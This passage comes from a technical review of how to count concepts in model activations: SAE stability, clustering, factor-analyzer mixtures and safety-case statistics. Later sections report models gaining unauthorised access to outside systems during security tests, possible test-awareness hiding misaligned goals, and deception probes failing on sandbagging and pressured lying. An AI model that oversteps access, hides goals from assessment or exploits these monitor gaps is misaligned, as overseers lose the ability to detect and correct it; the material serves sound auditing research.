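SAEs from different runs can agree poorly even when they have found the true features. Song and colleagues also simulated data from 80 known features and trained SAEs with 160 features each. The dictionaries matched the true features with an average similarity of 0.95 but matched one another with only 0.77, because the surplus features varied between runs.

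### What the unstable features have in common

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a match, meaning a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the original feature's. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

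The table shows how these shares varied by SAE type. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
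| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

ReLU SAEs were again more stable but reconstructed the activations less well. Longer training lowered the share of unstable features in the main TopK SAE, and this share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

To find out how much the unstable features matter, Gerasimov and colleagues deleted features from the codes and measured how much worse the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions became. They deleted four unstable features for every stable one, because unstable features fire less than half as often. Deleting the unstable features still did far less damage. Automatic descriptions of unstable features tended to be about spelling and punctuation, while those of stable features were more often about phrases and broader meanings.

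Taken together, however, the unstable features spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. The main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as that run's own main directions did. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 100 true features in 32 dimensions, where 20 of the features lay in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions describe the same plane, and each run found a different set.

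This explanation is plausible, but in GPT-2 the shared subspace is large. Its effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the features use, was 59% to 65% of the 768 available, or roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. For stable features the figure was about 80%. Part of that gap may arise because there are about five times as many stable features as unstable ones, and a smaller set of vectors has a lower effective rank even when the directions are random. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation does not prove that every unstable feature arises this way.

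When SAEs were trained on a GPT-2 with random weights, very few features were stable across seeds, although the automatic descriptions could still score well. Reappearance across seeds is therefore a better safeguard against meaningless features than a plausible description.

### Training for agreement

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds a small penalty on the size of the weights during training to make runs agree. In TopK SAEs on a 70-million-parameter model, the share of features that passed the strict matching test rose from under 2% to about 35% of those still in use. But in one configuration the penalty cut the number in use from 16,384 to 1,699, so the number of shared features rose from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty mostly selects a smaller dictionary, and they did not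 compare the result with an ordinary SAE of that size.

*Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) removes the encoder, which computes each code in a single pass and often misses the best code for the current dictionary. Its method, Consistent Sparse Dictionary Learning (ConSDL), searches for the best sparse code for each activation, then updates the dictionary, with a penalty on features that fire together and point in similar directions. Across 36 configurations on two image models and two small language models, the average similarity between runs was 0.84 for the directions and 0.78 for the codes. The best competing method for directions was 1.9% behind, and the best for codes was 13.3% behind.

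Two runs with the same seed and data agree perfectly, so agreement alone is easy to achieve. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, its public collection, started from the same seed. Similarities between those SAEs may partly reflect that shared seed.

There is some evidence that higher agreement brings a dictionary closer to the truth. In Choi and colleagues' simulations, agreement between runs correlated at 0.90 with recovery of the true directions. But they built the simulated activations as sparse sums of fixed directions, and real activations may not have that form. Agreement can also mislead. When they removed ConSDL's penalty on similar features in a test on an image model, agreement rose from 0.78 to 0.85, even though about 45% of the resulting features were near-duplicates.

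The count also still depends on dictionary size. In a small ConSDL dictionary for the same image model, one feature responded to golden retrievers. A dictionary four times as large, with more features active at once, had six related features for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. ConSDL makes each of these counts more repeatable but doesn't show which is right, so for now the count is more a convention than a measurement of the network's own units. The convention is still useful because other laboratories can check a repeatable count, but a claim about the network needs evidence from outside the training method.

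### Several clusters in one feature

Counting features also assumes that each one stands for a single thing. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. For each neuron or SAE feature, the PRISM method collects 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of activations. A separate model turns the excerpts into vectors, k-means sorts these into clusters, and a language model describes each cluster. One neuron in GPT-2 XL, which earlier work had labelled as possibly having a single meaning, responded to quantities, personal experiences and indefinite articles.

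PRISM uses five clusters for every feature rather than estimating the number, and Kopf and colleagues leave other values to future work. They treat a feature as having several meanings if the descriptions of its five clusters differ. For one feature, nearly all five descriptions mentioned units of time, so k-means had divided a single theme into five. The clusters also lie in the space of the separate text model, so they need not match any division in the network under study.

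The evidence is stronger for neurons than for SAE features. Kopf and colleagues tested how well a feature's activation separates new text that fits a description from ordinary text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The best of the five descriptions averaged 0.85 for neurons in GPT-2 XL, but only 0.57 and 0.54 for two sets of SAE features. Taking the best of five also inflates the score, which was still 0.65 when GPT-2 XL descriptions were assigned to the wrong neurons.

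Even if a feature's inputs reliably form several clusters, whether the feature has several meanings is open to dispute. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a set of inputs. By that definition, the inputs that activate a feature always form one concept, and the feature seems to have several meanings only relative to human vocabulary.

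### Seven deception features or one subspace

Suppose an auditor finds seven features for deception in one SAE. If each has a 30% chance of reappearing in a second run, as Paulo and Belrose's average for Llama suggests, about two of the seven would reappear. With Gerasimov and colleagues' average of 75%, about five would. The second run could also contain deception features that the first lacks, and a different dictionary size could split or merge features. The auditor should therefore report that one SAE, of a stated type, size and seed, has seven features that met a stated test for deception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, similarly recommends reporting stability across seeds and treating SAE features as one valid approximate decomposition.

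The seven features might also together cover something continuous. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) shows that an SAE can represent a curved set of activations in two ways. A few features can together span the whole space that contains the set, or many features can each cover one part of the set.

For points on a circle in a plane, the number of features needed depends on how many can be active at once. If several can be active together, three are enough to rebuild every point, since their non-negative combinations can cover the plane. If only one can be active at a time, the number depends on the error allowed. Seven evenly spaced features keep the squared error below 19% of each point's squared length, and fourteen are needed to keep it below 5%. Another run could learn the same seven features rotated by up to half the spacing between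 them. Each would still have a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with a feature from the first run, so the 0.7 threshold would count all seven as shared, even though the two runs divide the circle in different places.

In each of these cases the features span the same plane. An auditor could therefore train several SAEs, collect the deception features from each, and report how closely the subspaces spanned by these sets agree, with equally large sets of random features as a baseline. This would be sounder than reporting a count of seven because it does not depend on which directions each SAE learns.

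The claim about a subspace is also weaker. The subspace's dimension depends on how much variance the auditor keeps, and the auditor would learn little about one concept from a subspace with hundreds of dimensions. The auditor also can't tell from the subspace how many kinds of deception there are, since a plane can hold one continuous ring or several separate clusters.

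## Whether the subconcepts make a difference to the model

The tests so far compare a clustering with other clusterings or with data that contain no clusters. Another proposal is to use evidence from outside the clustering, and to call the parts of a split "subconcepts" only if they also differ in how often the model makes mistakes, in what happens when a researcher changes the activations, or in labels that people assigned independently. Gong and colleagues found evidence of this kind in the gradient agreement within the components of "violence".

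As with those gradients, a split can pass such a test even if its parts aren't separate groups, for example if the model's error rate rises steadily from simple prompts to complicated ones. The outside measure also must not be used to form the clusters, because that would guarantee some agreement.

### Differences in error rates

A classifier can do well on a class as a whole and badly on an unlabelled part of it. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) calls this hidden stratification. One of its examples is pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public set of chest X-rays. In 80% of the pneumothorax images, the patient already had a chest drain, the usual treatment. AUC is the probability that a classifier scores a random image with the condition above a random image without it. The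 classifier's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, which are the untreated, life-threatening cases.

A radiologist had found this problem by looking through the classifier's mistakes, so Oakden-Rayner and colleagues could check whether clustering would have found it too. They ran k-means, with K from 2 to 5, on the vectors that the network computes for the pneumothorax images just before its output. For each K, among clusters of more than 100 images, they picked the two whose error rates differed most. They then kept the pair whose centres were furthest apart. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the low-error cluster and 17% of those in the high-error cluster.

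The same procedure failed on X-rays of limbs labelled "abnormal". The classifier's AUC was 0.98 for images showing metal hardware and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease, so its performance also varied between groups within this class. But hardware appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other, and degenerative disease in 12% and 8%, so an auditor who relied on the clusters would have missed both groups.

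This procedure keeps only two clusters whatever K is, so it does not estimate the number of subgroups. Picking the clusters with the most different error rates also exaggerates the difference. If 1,000 images have an overall error rate of 20%, dividing them at random into five equal clusters gives an average gap of about 7 percentage points between the highest and lowest error rates. This problem does not affect the finding about drains, because the drain labels were not used to choose the clusters.

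More recent work uses Gaussian mixtures. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden groups in 22,281 chest X-rays that a classifier had checked for an enlarged heart. They used 15 clusters, the number they had fixed for all their experiments in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025). Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups defined by recorded facts such as age, sex and the angle of the X-ray.

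The wider range is weaker evidence than it seems, because the mixture was fitted partly to the classifier's own predictions. In the worst cluster, the classifier called almost every image positive, and about 61% of those patients had an enlarged heart, so its accuracy had to be about 0.61. This was also the only cluster whose AUC differed significantly from that of the remaining images. In the 2025 study, the gap between the best and worst clusters grew as Bissoto and colleagues gave the predictions more weight. The method can still help find images on which the classifier is unreliable, but the error gap is not independent evidence that those images belong together.

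A model may also do badly on a cluster without doing badly on the corresponding concept. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) tested whether people who are shown such clusters form correct hypotheses about a model's errors. According to *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024), they might not, because models that do badly on a discovered cluster often do not do badly on the full set of examples of the concept it seems to represent. For instance, a cluster of failures that all mention knives may contain only the knife prompts that the model gets wrong.

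The number of high-error clusters is not the number of faults either. *HiBug2* (2025) reports that fixing a model's errors on one group of images also improved its performance on overlapping groups. The number of clusters is also often still chosen by an internal criterion. *CB-SLICE* (2026) compares methods for finding groups of errors, and for most of the rival methods it uses the silhouette score to choose K between 2 and 20.

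### Agreement with independent labels

Labels that people assigned for another purpose can confirm a split, as the drain labels did, but a failure to match any label is weaker evidence against one, because the right label may not exist. When Bissoto and colleagues compared their 15 clusters with the recorded facts about each X-ray, some clusters matched the angle of the image or the presence of medical devices, and others matched nothing on record. Two clusters with similar profiles differed by 6 percentage points in accuracy, so something unrecorded may separate them.

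One cluster contained many patients with pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the classifier to reduce its worst error across groups, using only membership in this cluster as group information. On images with pacemakers, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for patients with and without the disease) rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. This is a good test in principle, because the pacemaker labels were not used in training. But only 200 test images had these labels, so the gain of 3.2 points is about one standard error.

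Agreement with labels doesn't determine K either. In another experiment, Bissoto and colleagues added a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, both or neither to the X-rays, which created four known groups. The clusters separated all four, but with the 15 clusters of the 2025 setup, at least one group must have been split among several. Splitting a cluster whose members all share a label gives two equally pure clusters, so purity can't show that K is too large. The adjusted Rand index can, because it also penalises separating points that share a label.

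### Mixtures that cover a language model's activations

Intervening means changing an activation while the model runs and observing the effect on its output. This is the most direct of the three criteria because it tests what the activation does. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues fitted mixtures of factor analyzers to two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested them by intervention.

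A factor analyzer is one component of such a mixture. In component k, an activation is

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε,

where μₖ is the centre, z is a short vector of standard Gaussian numbers, and ε is independent noise in each coordinate. The covariance is therefore WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where Ψ is a diagonal matrix that all components share. Here Wₖ has ten columns, so each component can stretch in ten directions of its own. Rotating the columns among themselves leaves the covariance unchanged, so the data determine the subspace that they span but not the individual columns.

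Shafran and colleagues set K to 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 and fitted each size to two layers of each model, using 100 million activations from general text. Some components were narrow, such as one for the word "National" in different contexts, and others were broad, such as one for film genres. With larger K, more of Gemma's components were narrow, but most of Llama's remained broad even at 32,000.

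A test of whether one theme extends over several components used 670 components from the mixtures with K = 8,000 and the three nearest neighbours of each, by distance between centres. A language model judged whether each neighbour shared the component's theme. At least one did for 61% of the components, at least two for 36%, and all three for 20%. For example, separate components for happiness and surprise belonged to a neighbourhood about emotions. On average, 39% of neighbours shared the theme. That figure is hard to interpret without the rate for randomly chosen pairs, especially as the instructions allowed themes that were related but somewhat different. The result is still good evidence against counting each component as a concept.

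Shafran and colleagues also measured how well each mixture reconstructs activations from new text. The table gives the mean squared error, which is comparable only within a row.

| Model and layer | K = 1,000 | K = 8,000 | K = 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 |

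As with k-means on any data, the error falls as K grows, with smaller gains after 8,000.

### Steering towards a component

Steering means changing activations to push a model's output towards a concept. Shafran and colleagues tested steering with 250 randomly chosen components per mixture. As the model continued the phrase "I think that", they moved the activation x part of the way to a component's centre, replacing it with (1 − α)x + αμₖ. Another language model rated how fluent each continuation was and how well it matched the component's description. On Gemma, the median score for components was about twice that for SAE features. On Llama it was about a third higher, apart from weaker results at layer 8. Prompting the model worked better than either method.

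Increasing K from 1,000 to 32,000 did not consistently improve steering. Shafran and colleagues suggest that the extra components may mostly split broad concepts into narrower ones, which fits the results for neighbours. But the test could not have shown which K is right, because it compared each component only with its own description. A single component for emotions and separate components for happiness and surprise could all score equally well.

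To test the split, a researcher could compare the two components by steering towards happiness and then towards surprise, rating the text for both emotions each time. If both interventions produced the same mixture of emotions, the split would make no difference to the model's output. If each mostly produced its own emotion, the split would pass the test, though a continuous range of emotions could produce the same result.

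### One component or many

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether a mixture can be used to locate a particular piece of information. In the RAVEL task, the information is a fact about an entity, such as the continent a city is in, and in a multiple-choice task it is the position of the correct answer. They changed only the part of the activation that a method identifies with the information, and checked whether the model's answer changed as it should. For the mixtures, they learned a mask to select which centres and directions to use.

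They repeated the test with the centres alone, on Gemma only, and with one factor analyzer in place of the mixture. The table gives accuracy in percent, with PCA and sparse autoencoders for comparison.

| Method | RAVEL continents, Gemma | Multiple choice, Gemma | Multiple choice, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of factor analyzers | 85.7 | 80.2 | 70.5 |
| Centres of the mixture only | 86 | 39 | not tested |
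| One factor analyzer | same as mixture | 35.0 | 34.8 |
| PCA | 70.0 | 77.9 | 74.3 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 71.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |

On RAVEL, one component did as well as many, so the results give no reason to prefer any K above one. On multiple choice, one component was clearly not enough at the rank tested, where rank is the number of columns in Wₖ. For these tests, Shafran and colleagues trained separate, smaller mixtures on the task data. They tried K = 25 and 50 for RAVEL and K = 100 and 250 for multiple choice, with two ranks each, and reported the best combination of K and rank. They did not test any value between 1 and 100 on multiple choice, so the results don't show how many components are needed, and two might have been enough.

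The comparison also changes the number of directions, not just the number of components. A single factor analyzer of rank 25 has 25 directions, while a mixture of 100 has 2,500, more than the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma's activations. PCA has no separate regions, yet it came close to the mixture on Gemma and beat it on Llama. The single factor analyzer may therefore have failed because it had too few directions, not because the information lies in separate regions. Testing a single factor analyzer of much higher rank, and mixtures with K = 2, 5 and 20, would help distinguish these explanations.

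### When one component stands for a whole concept

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, September 2026), an independent benchmark, compares ten ways of locating a concept that has many values. It uses six such concepts: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. Each method finds a region of activation space for the concept. The researchers draw random points from that region, steer the model towards each point as it answers an unrelated request, and examine the answers.

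A language model gives each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it expresses the concept, reads fluently and follows the request. A fourth score, also from 0 to 2, measures the variety of the answers. It adds two entropies, one over individual members, such as lions and owls, and one over categories, such as mammals and birds. Each entropy is scaled so that 1 means an even spread. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the four, which is low if any of them is low.

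Appapogu and colleagues trained mixtures of 9,000 factor analyzers on general text. For each concept, they kept only the component whose average responsibility was highest for prompts about the concept relative to other prompts. The table compares this component with one factor analyzer fitted directly to prompts about the concept.

| Model | Overall, mixture component | Overall, direct fit | Category variety, mixture component | Category variety, direct fit |
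|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 1.40 | 1.58 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.92 | 1.45 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 1.23 | 0.59 | 0.75 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.30 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 0.78 |

The mixture component covered fewer categories in all four models. For scale, a concept with six categories scores about 0.61 if the answers are spread evenly over only three of them. One would expect this narrower coverage if "animals" extended over several components and the researchers had kept only one, such as the component for mammals. Steering towards that component could still score well for expressing the concept, because every answer about a mammal is also about an animal.

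This explanation is plausible but untested. The mixture was trained on general text, whereas the direct fit used examples from nearly every category, and that alone could account for the difference. The component was also broader than the direct fit in one respect, since on Gemma-3-1B it produced 65 mentions of countries that were not in the researchers' data, compared with 26 for the direct fit. Appapogu and colleagues could test the explanation by keeping the best two, five or ten components and checking whether category variety rises. If variety rose, the results for one component would understate what the mixture had learned.

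The results for days show that a concept with a known number of values need not form that many clusters. Following earlier work, Appapogu and colleagues drew a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven days and sampled points all along it, including between the days. This method scored 1.93 on Gemma-3-27B, the highest of all methods, and 1.71 on Llama, below the direct fit's 1.80. A researcher can steer between the days along one continuous curve, even though readers see seven distinct days.

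### A different number for each task

Judging a split by its effects on the model gives a different K for each task. Shafran and colleagues used at most 50 components for RAVEL, at least 100 for multiple choice and at least 1,000 for steering. A K chosen this way therefore seems to describe the task as much as the network.

In an audit, however, the task can determine how finely to divide the prompts. Suppose an auditor has to show that a filter catches requests for violent images. Two kinds of violence need separate treatment if the filter misses them at different rates. If it misses both equally often, the auditor can merge them for this purpose, however far apart their activations are. This method is sound, but the resulting count depends on both the filter and the prompts, so a new filter would require a new count.

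Even with a fixed task, the number of clusters depends on the sample size. Suppose a filter misses 10% of the prompts in one cluster and 15% in another. With 200 prompts per cluster, the difference is about 1.5 standard errors, so the auditor might merge them. With 1,000, it is about 3.4 standard errors, and the auditor would keep them apart. To keep the count from changing with the sample size, the auditor can decide in advance on the smallest difference that matters, such as 5 percentage points, and collect enough prompts to detect it.

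A split that matters for the task may be one of several that matter equally. Suppose violent prompts vary in whether they mention a weapon and whether they are set in wartime, and all four combinations are equally common. The filter misses 10% of prompts with neither property, 20% with one and 30% with both. Dividing the prompts by weapon gives miss rates of 15% and 25%, and dividing them by setting gives the same rates. Both splits pass the test, and the results give no reason to call one of them the real pair of subconcepts.

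Bissoto and colleagues found something similar in real data. When they took the image features from a network trained on biomedical data instead, the differences in accuracy between clusters stayed about the same, but the clusters changed. Four of the 15 were now associated with lung diseases, compared with none before. The RAVEL results show the same ambiguity for interventions. A mixture's centres located the continent as well as the full mixture did, and so did a single factor analyzer, which has only one centre. The same information can therefore be described as a choice among regions or as a position within one subspace.

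An auditor who finds an effective split should therefore look for others, for example by repeating the analysis with different features or another seed. If several splits perform equally well, testing the filter on their combinations is safer than choosing one. In the weapon and wartime example, the group with a 30% miss rate appears only when the splits are combined.

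## What a safety case can rest on

An auditor who has tested a filter on several kinds of violence must still explain why the results show that the system is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out that reasoning so that others can check it.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model cannot carry out a cyberattack". Evidence consists of facts that reviewers can trust, such as test results. An argument is the reasoning for why the evidence supports the claim. A broad claim usually breaks down into narrower ones, each with its own argument and evidence.

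Safety cases come from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers work from exact specifications and can list the known ways for a system to fail. Lee and colleagues explain that this is harder for AI because developers find out what a model can do only after training it and often have no settled right answers to test it against. A company that builds on another company's model may also see it change without notice. AI safety cases therefore depend more on statistical inference from tests and less on deduction from a design. A reliable list of a concept's subconcepts would give an auditor a list of failures to check.

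Lee and colleagues sort evidence into seven families, including test results, expert judgement, formal proofs, data from use, and mechanistic evidence, which comes from a model's internals. A cluster count is mechanistic evidence. Lee and colleagues expect the families to overlap. The accuracy of a probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, belongs to two of them, because the probe uses the model's internals but the auditor measures its accuracy on examples.

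### What developers' reports rely on

California, New York and the European Union have rules that call for developers to report the risks of models they use internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that these rules leave much of the reports' content to the developer, and proposes a common format. The format sorts the evidence about a model that might misbehave into means, motive and opportunity. Interpretability results come under motive, along with records of past misbehaviour and "honeypot" tests, which give the model a tempting chance to misbehave.

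METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examines a real case of this kind. METR, an outside evaluation group, reviewed claims by the AI company Anthropic about its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that Anthropic's assessment, which included interpretability, had found no evidence of dangerous, coherent misaligned goals. Anthropic also claimed that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment, and METR rated its agreement with this as "uncertain". The model might recognise when it is being tested, and the assessment had already missed some minor misbehaviour and might also have missed something worse.

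A count of subconcepts doesn't show whether the method missed any. An auditor who reports five kinds of violence also has to show that the method would have found a sixth if there were one.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible. It said it was more confident in this because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

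Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case about misalignment on eight main claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from unknown misbehaviour confined to certain contexts is low. None of the eight is a count of subconcepts, and neither is any of the main claims that METR reviewed in March. No published safety case appears to rely on such a count, so an argument that does is hypothetical. The closest parallel in the August report is a listed limitation that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find, and more harmful, than Anthropic expects.

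### The argument from coverage

Suppose an auditor wants to show that a probe detects requests for violent images. With a cluster count, the argument might run as follows:

1. The example prompts represent violent requests as they will occur in use.
2. The concept has K subconcepts.
3. The auditor tested the probe on each of them.
4. The probe did well on each of them.

Therefore, the probe covers the concept.

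The conclusion doesn't follow even if all four premises are true. A probe can do well on a subconcept on average and still fail on part of it, as the X-ray classifier did on patients without a chest drain. The argument also needs the assumption that the probe works about equally well throughout each subconcept.

The first premise can fail without anyone noticing, because a sample doesn't show what it leaves out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have reached the internet, looking for cases where its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. It found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, it found a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic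 then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. No analysis of the original 141,000 transcripts could have revealed the fourth incident, however well it clustered them.

Overcounting and undercounting subconcepts do different kinds of harm. If the count, K, is too small, a cluster can hide a subtype that the probe often misses. Suppose a subtype makes up 2% of a cluster, and the probe misses half of that subtype and nothing else. An auditor who runs 60 random tests in the cluster then has a probability of 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%, of finding no misses.

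If K is too large, the main problem is that each cluster gets fewer tests, which the auditor can partly offset by pooling the results. But an inflated count can also make the testing look broader than it was. For example, if four of five clusters are pieces of one group, good results on all five cover only two kinds of violence.

A correct cluster count is not enough for a safety case, because a method can return the right K with the wrong groups, as k-means did on Hennig's mixture of five Gaussians.

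The claim that the auditor tested every subconcept has a related weakness. A mixture model can confidently assign even a distant prompt to a component, so the auditor would count a prompt of an unknown kind as another test of a known kind. The distance check that Gong and colleagues used would catch some of these prompts, and the auditor should read the prompts it flags instead of discarding them.

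### Probes that detect some kinds of deception

The remaining premise is that the probe does well on every subconcept. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested this for deception in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* and found large differences in how well probes did on different kinds.

Natarajan and colleagues trained their probes on pairs of examples. Both examples in a pair presented the same factual statement as if it were the language model Gemma 2 9B's own response. In one, the model was first instructed to pretend to be an honest person, and in the other, a deceptive one. The probes learned to identify the instruction from the model's activations. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement so that the probes could not rely on whether the statement was true. They then tested the probes on ten sets of responses that Gemma wrote itself, in scenarios involving different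 kinds of deception.

The table gives the AUC for five of the ten sets. The AUC here is how often a deceptive response scores above an honest one, and 0.5 is chance. The standard probe uses the general instructions above, while the matched probe uses instructions about one kind of deception, such as concealment or lying under pressure.

| Test set | Standard probe | Best matched probe |
|---|---|---|
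| Persuasion game with explicit instructions to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lying under pressure about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

An auditor who tested the standard probe only on explicit lies would have called it excellent. But it did worse than guessing on lies told under pressure, because it usually scored honest responses higher than deceptive ones.

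Natarajan and colleagues also looked for the best single probe, using small validation samples from three of the sets. The probe they found raised the average AUC only to 0.721. They acknowledge that the higher figure of 0.797 is optimistic, because they chose the best matched probe for each set after seeing the results. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that much of the gain from matching is available when the kind of deception is known in advance.

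Earlier probes had similar gaps. Natarajan and colleagues cite 2024 work in which probes for true and false statements failed on simple negations of their own training sentences. They also cite a 2025 probe by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues that had an AUC above 0.96 for sandbagging and insider trading. The standard probe in the table uses the same instructions as that probe but scored only 0.518 on sandbagging. Differences in the model or setup may explain the lower score, but an auditor still can't assume that a result for one kind of deception carries over to another system.

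When Natarajan and colleagues trained a probe on four fifths of each test set and tested it on the remaining fifth, the AUC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten sets. The activations therefore usually contain enough information to separate deceptive from honest responses, and the weak results come from poor transfer. The high scores also show that a test can be misleading when its examples are too similar to the training data, since the probe may have learned a set's topic or format along with the deception.

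The results are strong evidence that one average score is not enough, but weaker evidence about the number of subconcepts, because the ten sets differ in their scenarios and in how researchers built them, as well as in the kind of deception. The instructions came from a list of 16 kinds of deception published in 1991, so 16 is the number of categories in a human classification, not the number of clusters in Gemma.

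A high AUC for every kind of deception would not be enough either, because a probe in use needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Suppose the scores of honest and deceptive responses follow Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 and means 2.9 apart, which gives an AUC of 0.98. A threshold that raises false alarms on 5% of honest responses misses about 10% of deceptive ones. If the honest and deceptive scores for a second kind of deception are all 2 points lower, the AUC is still 0.98, but the same threshold misses about 77% of the deceptive responses. An auditor should therefore report the miss rate at the threshold in use.

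Natarajan and colleagues suggest combining several specialised probes, which would produce more false alarms. If 16 probes each independently raise false alarms on 1% of honest responses, about 15% of honest responses will trigger at least one.

### What a perfect test score can rule out

Even perfect results support only limited conclusions about rare subtypes. If a subtype makes up 0.5% of cases, there is about a 13% chance (0.995⁴⁰⁰) that 400 random examples include none of it. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 598 examples.

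But one example is not enough to form a cluster. If BIC needs 30 to 75 points to keep the subtype separate, as in the earlier ten-dimensional illustration, the auditor would have to collect about 6,000 to 15,000 examples.

Tests of a probe have a similar limit. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%:

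m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

With no misses in 300 tests, the bound is about 1%. If the auditor divides the same 300 tests equally among several groups and again finds no misses, the bound for each group is much weaker. The last column of the table gives more conservative bounds, which divide the 5% risk of error equally among the groups so that all the bounds hold together with 95% confidence.

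| Groups | Tests per group | Bound for one group | Bounds for all groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 60 | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 30 | 9.5% | 16% |
| 20 | 15 | 18% | 33% |
| 50 | 6 | 39% | 68% |

To get the bound for each of five groups down to 1%, the auditor needs about 1,500 tests.

If the 300 tests are a random sample of violent requests in use, the overall miss rate is still below about 1% after the tests are divided by subtype. This also limits the miss rate on any one subtype. A subtype with share w and miss rate m adds w × m to the overall miss rate, so m can't exceed 1%/w. For a subtype that makes up a fifth of cases, the limit is 5%. For one that makes up 0.5%, there is no limit. A probe that missed every case of it, and nothing else, would still pass all 300 tests 22% of the time.

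These calculations assume that the tests are independent. If the 300 prompts come from 30 templates with ten variants each, and all variants of a template pass or fail together, the auditor has only 30 independent tests. The overall bound then rises from 1% to 9.5%.

### Estimating what the sample left out

The Good–Turing estimate approximates the probability that the next example belongs to a subtype not yet seen. If people assign a subtype to each of n random examples, and f₁ subtypes appear exactly once, the estimate is f₁/n.

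If one example is removed from the sample at random, its subtype will be missing from the remaining examples only if it was the sole member of that subtype, which happens with probability f₁/n. The removed example represents the next one to arrive.

For instance, if four subtypes appear exactly once in 400 examples, the estimated share of unseen subtypes is 1%. The standard error of this estimate is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of subtypes that appear exactly once and exactly twice, and n is the number of examples. If three subtypes appear twice, the standard error is about 0.8 percentage points.

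The estimate is for the combined share of all unseen subtypes. It doesn't show how many there are or how dangerous they are. It can also be zero when the sample has missed a subtype with, for example, a 0.5% share, because f₁ is zero whenever every subtype in the sample appears at least twice.

An auditor can't apply the formula to clusters that BIC has selected. BIC almost never keeps a cluster with a single member, so f₁ and the estimate would both be zero however much was missing. Prompts from templates cause the same problem, because each phrase occurs many times by design. The auditor needs natural examples and people who label them one at a time. The estimate still depends on how finely they label, since finer labels produce more subtypes that appear only once.

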